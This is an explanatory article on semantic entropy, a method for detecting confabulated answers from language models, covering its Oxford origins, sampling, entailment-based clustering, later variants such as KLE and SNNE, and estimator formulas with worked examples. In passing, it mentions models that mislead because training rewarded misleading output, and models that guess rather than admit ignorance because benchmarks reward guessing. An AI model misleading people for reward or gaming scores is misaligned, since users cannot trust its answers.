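# Semantic entropy as a detector of confabulations in language model answers

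## What confabulation is and why uncertainty can reveal it

Semantic entropy is a statistical measure of how much a language model's answers to the same question differ in meaning over several attempts. Researchers use it to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produces a continuation of the text it is given, which reads as smoothly when it is false as when it is true. High semantic entropy is a sign that the model may be making an answer up, and researchers can compute it without knowing the right answer.

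Semantic entropy comes from the University of Oxford. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*, a poster at a 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety. A full paper with the same title followed in 2023 at ICLR, another machine learning conference. The fullest version appeared in *Nature* on June 19, 2024. In that article, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested newer models, extended the method to whole paragraphs and fixed some software bugs. According to an accompanying OATML blog post of the same title, those bugs had made the ICLR results look much worse than they should have.

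All four *Nature* authors (Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal) were affiliated with OATML, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group, which Gal leads. Gal was also research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute. Farquhar was also a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, as Christ Church's *AI ‘hallucination’ research led by Yarin Gal and team appears in Nature* records, but this was not a DeepMind paper. The University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* presents it as Oxford research partly funded by the Alan Turing Institute.

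### Tokens, samples and temperature

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one of them at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new set of probabilities for the following position. The loop runs until the software draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer **s** to a question **x** is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

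$$P(\mathbf{s}\mid \mathbf{x})=\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{<i},\mathbf{x})$$

Here $s_i$ is the answer's *i*th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer in this way, and each reply is one sample from that distribution. The sample depends on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so the same question can get a different reply when the seed changes.

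Temperature controls how varied the draws are. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, temperature 1 leaves those numbers unchanged, while temperature 0.1 turns them into roughly 0.98 and 0.02. At the low temperature, a user would see the first token nearly every time and might think the answer was settled, although the model had given the alternative a 40% chance. Farquhar and colleagues sample at temperature 1 to see how much the answers vary. They also draw a single answer at 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, which they grade as right or wrong.

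### Wrong and arbitrary

A language model's false statements are usually called hallucinations, but that term has grown so broad that it now covers, in the words of OATML, "almost every kind of being wrong." Farquhar and colleagues use the narrower term "confabulations" for false statements that are also arbitrary, meaning that they depend on details that should make no difference, such as the random seed.

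"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" gives the example of a medical question, "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant form of the protein KRAS known as G12C. Under identical instructions, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is a different mutation. The two answers differ by one letter and look equally professional. A reader who sees only one answer has little basis for judging it, but asking the question five or ten times will reveal the disagreement. The disagreement shows that the model is unreliable on this question but not which answer is wrong, so a score based on it attaches the same warning to G12C as to G12D.

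The definition excludes several other kinds of error. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training texts will repeat it whatever the seed. A systematic failure of reasoning or generalization can also produce the same wrong result repeatedly. Farquhar and his colleagues also exclude lies in pursuit of a reward, where training has in effect rewarded the model for misleading output. They regard all of these as different mechanisms with a similar symptom, which need their own remedies. The exclusion is large, because a measure of variation cannot detect an error that stays the same in every sample, and Farquhar, in the Christ Church notice, places the most dangerous failures of AI among those that are "confident and systematic."

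The boundary of confabulation is less clear in practice than in the definition. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten independent trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1. The cause looks systematic, since a model that receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K never handles its letters separately, and a later model that spelled the word out letter by letter counted correctly. That places the error among the exclusions, which are based on cause. But the wrong answers varied, so the error also fits the definition of confabulation, which is based on behavior. A detector relies only on behavior, so it would have a chance of catching this error.

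### Why models answer anyway

In a purer case from the same paper, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. All were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses first to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. Their argument compares writing a statement with an easier task, sorting ready-made statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. They then prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

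$$\text{err}\;\ge\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{sort}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

The left side is the share of errors in what the model writes, and err<sub>sort</sub> is its error rate at sorting. The fraction compares the number of valid statements with the number of plausible errors. It is tiny for birthdays, where every correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, and ordinary pretraining pushes it toward zero. So the sorting error dominates, and it is bound to be high for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from a person's name. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

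Despite that bound, a finished product could avoid wrong answers. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, and later training could in principle teach a model to reply that way when it should. But most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. In the paper's survey of ten widely used tests, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. With a confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. The proof about pretraining is solid under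 its assumptions. The paper supports its claim about grading with the survey and an argument about what tests reward, but no training experiment, though the claim fits the behavior of current models.

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, that had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The model has no search tools and is told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines a "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial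 Analysis, November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model. The newer Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50%.

Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies only to the other 42%, and it gave wrong answers to fewer than 5% of all questions. The rate also doesn't separate arbitrary errors from repeated ones, because Jackson and colleagues compute their scores from one sample per question. A wrong date that would change on the next attempt counts the same as one that would come back every time. They ran some models ten times and found that the overall score barely moved, but individual answers could still have changed from run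 to run. The 59% therefore measures how much the model guesses, but not how much of that guessing a detector of confabulations could catch.

### Measuring the spread

Such a detector can work because guessing tends to affect the model's probabilities. A well-calibrated model puts nearly all its probability on one birthday if that date appears in thousands of documents, but spreads it over many dates if the training data do not settle the answer, so its sampled answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues build on the principle that a model's distribution should be uncertain where its output will be arbitrary. A weakness of this principle is that it relies on the probabilities being informative. Kalai and colleagues note that pretrained models are often well calibrated, but that later reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs, can pull a model's probabilities away from the actual frequencies.

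Entropy turns the spread into a number. For a question **x** with possible answers *y*, it is

$$H(Y\mid \mathbf{x})=-\sum_y P(y\mid \mathbf{x})\,\ln P(y\mid \mathbf{x})$$

Each answer contributes its probability times the logarithm of that probability, and the minus sign makes the total positive. The drug question can illustrate this with invented probabilities. If the model always answers G12C, the entropy is 0. If it answers G12C nine times in ten and G12D otherwise, the entropy is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.33. An even split gives 0.69. For a birthday question, a model that gave all 365 dates equal probability would score 5.90. However, the formula doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. A model that gave the wrong answer, G12D, nine times in ten and G12C otherwise would also score 0.33, and one that always answered G12D would score 0, the same as a model that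 was always right.

Experiments are therefore needed to test whether entropy predicts mistakes. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Pure guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose two wrong answers score 1.2 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. There are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a cut-off score first.

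The labels in these experiments mark whether answers are wrong, not whether they are arbitrary, so every learned misconception that a model repeats with full confidence counts against the detector. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. That is fair for confabulations, but the measured figure is the relevant one for a user who simply wants to know whether an answer is wrong.

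Entropy over the exact wording of answers, which researchers call naive entropy, also counts differences in phrasing as uncertainty. Asked for the capital of France, a model may reply "Paris," "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris." If the three are equally likely, the formula gives 1.10, well above the score for an even split between the right and the wrong drug target, even though all three answers name the same city. OATML says earlier attempts to measure variation in the output did not work very well because they confused different wordings of the same answer with different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning before calculating entropy.

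## Sorting sampled answers by meaning

Mistakes in grouping the sampled answers make the semantic entropy inaccurate. The model looks more uncertain than it is if the software splits one meaning into two groups, and more certain than it is if the software merges two meanings into one.

### Drawing the answers

Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to each question at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. The prompt asks for "a single brief but complete sentence." Two limits exclude improbable tokens. Top-K sampling, with K set to 50, keeps only the 50 most probable tokens at each position. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, nucleus sampling drops the last one because the first three add up to 0.95.

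The score computed from these ten answers applies to the question as a whole, but only the separate answer drawn at temperature 0.1 is labeled right or wrong.

Farquhar and his colleagues did not find the method very sensitive to the details of sampling, but in the 2023 paper, Kuhn and colleagues found that the temperature and the sampling method affected the results. Testing OPT, an older family of open models, they got the best results at a temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones too many bad answers. They also tried a form of beam search, which concentrates on the most probable answers. This made the answers less diverse and lowered the AUROC from 0.758 to 0.735. Taking more than ten samples brought no significant improvement. The best temperature may depend on the model and the score. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman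 (2025) tested a related score on the newer Llama-3.1-8B and found that 0.5 was too low and 2.0 too high.

### Entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Farquhar and colleagues count two answers as equivalent in meaning if each entails the other. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other, so they are equivalent. Neither entails "Paris is a large city in France", so that answer has a different meaning.

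The test has to take the question into account. The single word "Paris" is not a statement and entails nothing by itself, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as the full sentence. For a question **x** and answers **s** and **s′**, the rule is therefore

$$E_{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{s}')\iff \big[(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{s})\Rightarrow(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{s}')\big]\ \text{and}\ \big[(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{s}')\Rightarrow(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{s})\big]$$

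True sameness of meaning is transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A new answer that matches one member of a cluster must then match them all, so a single comparison per cluster is enough. The algorithm of Kuhn and colleagues relies on this:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Compare the next answer with the first member of an existing cluster, checking entailment in both directions.
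3. If both checks succeed, add the answer to that cluster.
4. If not, try the next cluster. If no cluster matches, start a new one with this answer.
5. Repeat until every answer has a cluster.

The algorithm is "greedy" because it assigns each answer to a cluster immediately and never revisits the choice. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* gives a set of answers that can illustrate the process. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" starts a cluster. "It's in Rome" doesn't match, so it starts another. "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower" and "in France's capital, Paris" both join the first cluster. The Paris cluster ends up with three answers and the Rome cluster with one.

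The number of clusters alone gives some indication of whether the model is right. In the 2023 experiments on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten answers from the largest OPT model formed 1.89 clusters on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The gap was smaller on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage it is given. There the averages were 1.27 clusters when it was right and 1.77 when it was wrong.

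### The judges of entailment

People are too slow to judge whether one answer entails another, so Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model. It had extra training on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They joined the question to each answer and had the model assign one of those three labels to the two resulting texts. They then swapped the texts and repeated the check.

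They tested DeBERTa on 300 hand-labeled cases for each dataset. Its classifications matched the labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (their appendix gives 95.3%). Those figures are for sensible answers. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and accuracy on 100 hand-checked cases fell to 61%.

Even at 92.7% accuracy, errors add up over a batch. If all ten answers mean the same, the algorithm compares nine of them with the first. If each comparison had an independent 92.7% chance of being right, the chance of getting all nine right would be only about 51%. The real figure is probably higher, since many sampled answers are nearly identical and easy to match. Wrongly putting one answer in its own cluster would also raise the entropy only to 0.33, far below the 2.30 of ten separate clusters.

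For the full-sentence answers in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. They gave it the question and two possible answers, and prompted it to judge whether the first semantically entails the second, using the same three labels. They chose it because its labels agreed well with those of human raters and worked well for detecting confabulations. They kept DeBERTa for checking claims in biographies, with a looser rule that accepts entailment in one direction if neither answer contradicts the other.

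DeBERTa remains in use. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (November 2026) combines DeBERTa-large with the same greedy rule. Recent audits have found error rates close to those of 2023. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) puts the clustering accuracy of a larger DeBERTa model at 94%. Claude 4.5 checked the clusters, and researchers then reviewed its verdicts by hand. Most of the errors were wordy refusals, such as answers opening with "I am not sure, but...", which DeBERTa failed to recognize as equivalent. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that another small entailment model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. That audit did not look for wrong splits, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

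### Wrong splits, wrong merges and the order of answers

The best-known wrong split comes from the *Nature* article. Asked when the digital service of BSkyB, a British broadcaster, was launched, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "in 1998" and sometimes "on 1 October 1998." The clustering put the year and the full date in different groups, so the question got a high semantic entropy and a false warning. Naive entropy, which usually does worse, gave no warning for this question. The wrong split came from the definition, which treats a difference in precision as a difference in meaning. The judge made no logical error, since the full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date.

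Extra detail can have the same effect on a larger scale. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) includes a debugging log of samples that correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added invented history and statistics. A short answer does not entail the additions in a longer one, so the entropy was near its maximum although nearly all the samples agreed on the city. The remedy was to extract a short answer from each sample before clustering. The paper also reports that putting "Question:" and "Answer:" labels around the texts made an MNLI-trained judge miss entailment even between nearly identical answers. This is a problem because the judge needs the question to interpret a short answer, and it suggests that the input format needs testing too.

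Farquhar and colleagues describe the opposite error in their blog post, where the system merged two answers with different meanings. The question was which organ encephalitis inflames, and the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. The two terms are close in everyday use, but the central nervous system also includes the spinal cord, and that difference determines whether the answer is right. Such a merge hides real disagreement between the sampled answers. The researchers advise anyone who wants to use the method in production to check examples from their own use case.

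Such errors also break the transitivity the algorithm depends on. Suppose a judge accepts "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, and also "central nervous system" and "brain and spinal cord", but rejects "brain" and "brain and spinal cord". If "brain" comes first, "central nervous system" joins its cluster and "brain and spinal cord" starts a second one, giving an entropy of 0.64. If "central nervous system" comes first, the other two both join it and the entropy is 0. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that it was not noticeable in practice, because most of the clusters they inspected were clear-cut.

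Researchers have proposed ways to remove the dependence on order. *HEDGE* (2025), which deals with questions about images, groups two answers together if each entails the other or if a chain of such pairs connects them. A single wrong verdict can then join two large groups, so the method adds a filter for contradictions. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) treats the verdicts as noisy evidence. It assumes that the judge links two answers with one probability if they share a meaning and with another if they don't. It then looks for the groups that best fit the whole pattern of links, so a few wrong verdicts matter less.

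### One language model checking another

In the *Nature* experiments on short answers, a language model such as LLaMA 2 answers the question, GPT-3.5 groups the answers, and GPT-4 grades the low-temperature answer against a reference. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Australia, discussed this use of language models in a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the article. She called it "fighting fire with fire", according to Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*, and wrote that evaluating such a method with a language model "does seem circular, and might be biased."

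Farquhar and colleagues report in their blog post that checking whether two answers share a meaning is much easier for a language model than answering the original question. This is plausible for most factual questions. Telling the names KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D apart, for example, requires no knowledge of cancer drugs. But in the encephalitis case, the judge did need medical knowledge to distinguish the answers. A judge with the same gaps in knowledge as the answering model could miss the distinctions on which that model is unreliable.

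Verspoor's worry applies to grading as well as grouping. In the 2023 experiments, however, Kuhn and colleagues graded answers by word overlap with the reference, without a language model, and semantic entropy still outperformed length-normalized naive entropy on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.802. Bias in a language model grader therefore can't explain the whole advantage. For the *Nature* article, the team also checked the grouping and the grading against human judgments.

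### Graded similarity instead of clusters

Clusters are all or nothing. "Apple" is as separate from "Granny Smith" as it is from "house", an example used by Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*. Their method, KLE for short, keeps the ten samples and the entailment judge but replaces the clusters with degrees of similarity. It has four steps:

1. **Build a graph.** Each answer is a point, and each pair of answers gets a link with a weight. Every direction of entailment adds 1, every neutral verdict 0.5 and every contradiction 0. Two equivalent answers therefore have a weight of 2, and a year and a matching full date have 1.5.
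2. **Compute the graph's Laplacian.** This is the matrix $L=D-W$, where *W* holds the weights and the diagonal matrix *D* holds the total weight at each point.
3. **Let similarity spread.** The "heat kernel" $K=e^{-tL}$ describes how much heat would flow from each point to every other along the links in a time *t*. Answers with many strong connections, direct or indirect, end up close together. The method then rescales *K* so that its diagonal entries add up to 1.
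4. **Take the entropy of the eigenvalues.** The eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub> of the rescaled matrix also add up to 1, so the entropy formula applies to them as it does to probabilities:

$$\text{KLE}=-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i$$

This quantity is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states. The score is low when the answers are tightly connected, because one eigenvalue dominates, and high when they form separate groups, which give several large eigenvalues.

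The formulas can be worked through for ten answers, with *t* at its usual value of 0.3 and semantic entropy computed from the cluster sizes alone:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | KLE |
|---|---|---|
| All equivalent | 0 | 0.15 |
| Five "1998", five "1 October 1998" | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Five "1998", five "2001" | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| All different, every pair neutral | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| All different, every pair contradictory | 2.30 | 2.30 |

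KLE distinguishes a harmless split between a year and a full date from a real conflict between two years, while semantic entropy gives both the same score. But because neutral verdicts get half credit, ten unrelated answers oddly score slightly lower than an even split between two contradictory ones. This could matter for the *Nature* article's question about the function of the protein STARD10. LLaMA 2 gave a different function each time, and a judge might well call those answers neutral because a protein can have several functions.

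Nikitin and colleagues prove that KLE includes semantic entropy as a special case. If the matrix has one block for each cluster, with equal entries inside the block and zeros elsewhere, each block contributes a single nonzero eigenvalue equal to the cluster's probability, and the two entropies are equal. Across 60 combinations of 12 models and five datasets, the heat kernel version did best overall. With Llama 2 70B Chat, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical questions. But with Falcon 40B on questions from Google searches, the heat kernel version scored 0.76 and semantic entropy scored 0.78, a difference within the margin of error.

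Later comparisons are less favorable to KLE. Nguyen and colleagues found that the heat kernel version did worse on Llama-3.1-8B than the simplest form of semantic entropy, which just counts the answers in each cluster. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that answer questions about images, using the same samples and judge for both methods. The average AUROC was 0.74 for KLE and 0.71 for semantic entropy, and KLE was ahead on short, sentence-length and long answers. The gain is small, but it requires no further samples or entailment checks. This study's version of KLE counts only the directions in which entailment holds and gives no credit for neutral verdicts. In the table above, that rule would raise the score for ten unrelated answers to 2.30 and the score for the year and full date to 0.61.

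Nguyen and colleagues start from a different weakness, the length of answers. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave answers of 4.1 words on average, against 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B, and longer answers formed more clusters. Once each of ten answers has its own cluster, the entropy based on cluster sizes is always 2.30, whether the answers nearly agree or flatly conflict. Their alternative, SNNE, skips clustering and compares every answer **a**<sub>i</sub> with all *n* answers, including itself:

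$$\text{SNNE}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{a}_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *f* measures similarity and τ controls how strongly the closest answers dominate the inner sum. The score is low when most answers have near neighbors, and a single outlier barely affects it. SNNE outperformed both semantic entropy and KLE on average over five question sets. It also outperformed them on summaries and translations, where clusters are least useful because the outputs are longer.

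*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) keeps the groups but lets an answer belong partly to several. It also replaces the von Neumann entropy with a Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable setting for how much rare meanings count. Partial membership beat assigning each answer to a single group on all four datasets tested. The paper's similarity measure combines entailment verdicts with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with related meanings near one another. An even mix worked best, and relying almost entirely on embeddings worked worst. Two answers about the same topic can have similar embeddings even if they contradict each other.

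*Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless replaced the entailment judge in KLE with embeddings alone. The method had the highest average AUROC across 30 settings, 0.793, but roughly tied with semantic entropy when the two were compared setting by setting. It worked best at the narrowest similarity range tested, where only almost identical answers count as similar. At that range it behaves much like clustering, which may be why it avoids the problem that Li and Du found. Its main advantage is that it needs no separate entailment model.

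Other successors extend the idea to computer programs and to individual tokens. *Code-MUE* (2026) runs the sampled programs, measures how similarly they behave and takes the von Neumann entropy of the resulting graph. It compares behavior because similar text is a poor guide to meaning in code, where changing one character can change the result. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) uses a graph of the alternative tokens that could appear within a claim. Tokens that do not contradict one another produce a low score, even if the model's probability is spread over many of them.

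## Turning groups of answers into an uncertainty score

Once the sampled answers are in groups, each group needs a probability. For a meaning cluster *c*, this is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in it, each of which is a product of token probabilities:

$$P(c\mid \mathbf{x})=\sum_{\mathbf{s}\in c}P(\mathbf{s}\mid \mathbf{x})=\sum_{\mathbf{s}\in c}\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{<i},\mathbf{x})$$

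Semantic entropy is the usual entropy formula with clusters in place of answers:

$$\text{SE}(\mathbf{x})=-\sum_c P(c\mid \mathbf{x})\,\ln P(c\mid \mathbf{x})$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The naive entropy is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.4\ln 0.4+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.94$$

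Semantic entropy first adds the two Paris answers together, which leaves clusters of 0.9 and 0.1:

$$-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.33$$

If the second answer were "Rome" instead of "It's Paris", no answers would be merged and both scores would be 0.94. The gap of 0.62 in the original example comes from the model's uncertainty about how to phrase "Paris". With exact probabilities, naive entropy always equals semantic entropy plus the average uncertainty about wording within the clusters, so grouping can lower the score but never raise it.

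A cluster's probability measures how likely the model is to give an answer with that meaning, not how likely the answer is to be true. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model that assesses a patient. One prompt yields "urgent review" with a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with 0.15, while a reworded prompt with the same information yields 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the combined probability of an urgent answer remains 0.60. Dixon argues that even the 0.60 needs calibration against known cases before anyone can read it as the chance that the patient's condition is urgent. In his illustration, calibration reduces it to 0.51. In his experiments with two models, grouped probabilities were largely stable when he paraphrased the prompt, but the order of the evidence still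 affected them.

### From all possible answers to ten

The formulas sum over every possible wording, and no computer can list them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> sequences of ten tokens. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster, then divide each sum by the total for all clusters so that the results add up to one. They call this a "Rao–Blackwellized Monte Carlo integration". Monte Carlo methods make estimates from random samples.

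Suppose a sample contains two wordings of "Paris", with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, and one of "London", with 0.10. Together, these wordings cover 0.40 of the model's total probability. Dividing each meaning's total by 0.40 gives Paris 0.75 and London 0.25, and the semantic entropy is 0.56. The calculation assumes that the unseen wordings are split between the meanings in the same proportions as the sampled ones.

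### Length normalization

Long answers have low probabilities because they contain more tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens has a probability of 0.73 and an answer of twelve tokens has 0.28. A short answer would then outweigh a full sentence even if the model assigned the same probability to every token in both.

Length normalization replaces the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities with their average:

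$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(s_i\mid s_{<i},\mathbf{x})$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens. Converting the result back from a logarithm gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so both answers above now have a value of 0.9. An answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 goes from 0.36 to 0.71.

The Oxford team uses length normalization but concedes that it has "little theoretical justification in the literature." Using it assumes that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. That may be wrong, since a longer answer has more places where the model could have said something else. Kuhn and colleagues note that longer answers may really be more uncertain on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are usually a word or a short phrase. In their experiments, length normalization had a large effect on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none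 on TriviaQA.

The normalized values are no longer probabilities. Three wordings of "Paris" at 0.9 each add up to 2.7. The logarithm of 2.7 is positive, so that cluster would contribute −2.68 to the entropy, which should never be negative. Dividing each cluster's sum by the total for all clusters prevents this.

Later evidence on whether normalization helps is mixed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) tested the 2024 estimator with and without it on three models and four question sets. Normalization gave a higher AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations with five samples per question, but a lower one in 10 of the 12 with two samples. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the researchers found it difficult to say which version was better.

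Normalization also brings the weights of different answers closer together. For example, before normalization, a three-token answer with a probability of 0.36 counts 18 times as much as a twelve-token answer with a probability of 0.02. Afterward, their weights are almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.72. If all answers have roughly the same weight, the calculation comes close to counting them.

### Counting answers instead of weighing them

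Discrete semantic entropy does exactly that. It sets the probability of each cluster to its share of the samples, so it works even if the model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it because GPT-4 did not reveal them at the time. If *n*<sub>i</sub> of the *M* samples fall into cluster *i*, the score is

$$\text{DSE}(\mathbf{x})=-\sum_i \frac{n_i}{M}\ln\frac{n_i}{M}$$

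Suppose ten invented answers to a question about a year fall into three groups:

| Answer | Samples | Share | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1999 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 2001 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The score is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Full agreement would score 0, and ten different years would score ln 10, or about 2.30. One way to interpret 0.90 is to raise *e* to that power, which gives about 2.5. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among two or three equally likely answers.

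The maximum score depends on the number of samples. For five answers, it is ln 5, or about 1.61. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, divides the score by the logarithm of the number of samples to get a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the example scores 0.39.

Counting gives nearly the same results as weighing. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the two sets of cluster probabilities for five open models on four question sets. The average share of probability that would have to move between clusters to make the two sets identical ranged from 0.1% to 5.3%, depending on the model and question set. Weighing had an advantage when a very rare meaning appeared among the ten answers, because it can give that answer less than the tenth of the total that counting gives it.

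Weighting samples by probability can distort the score when the same wording comes up more than once. The implementation in *OpenHalDet* (2026), another benchmark, gives every sample a weight based on its probability and adds up the weights in each cluster. Unless the software removes duplicates first, a likely wording gets too much weight, because it appears more often and has a larger weight each time. In the Paris example with many samples, using raw probabilities as weights would push the score toward 0.11 instead of the correct 0.33. Length normalization reduces the distortion by making the weights more equal.

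### The 2023 and 2024 estimators

The 2023 paper defines semantic entropy in the same way as the 2024 article, but estimates it with a different formula:

$$\text{SE}(\mathbf{x})\approx-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\ln P(C_i\mid \mathbf{x})$$

Here |*C*| is the number of distinct clusters in the sample. The formula takes the negative logarithm of each cluster's probability and averages the results with equal weight. The 2024 formula weights each logarithm by the cluster's probability. For clusters of 0.9 and 0.1, the equal-weight average is (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or 1.20, while the weighted sum is 0.33. The gap grows as the model becomes more certain:

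| Probabilities of the two clusters | 2023 formula | 2024 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.06 |

As long as both meanings appear in the sample, the 2023 score goes up when it should go down.

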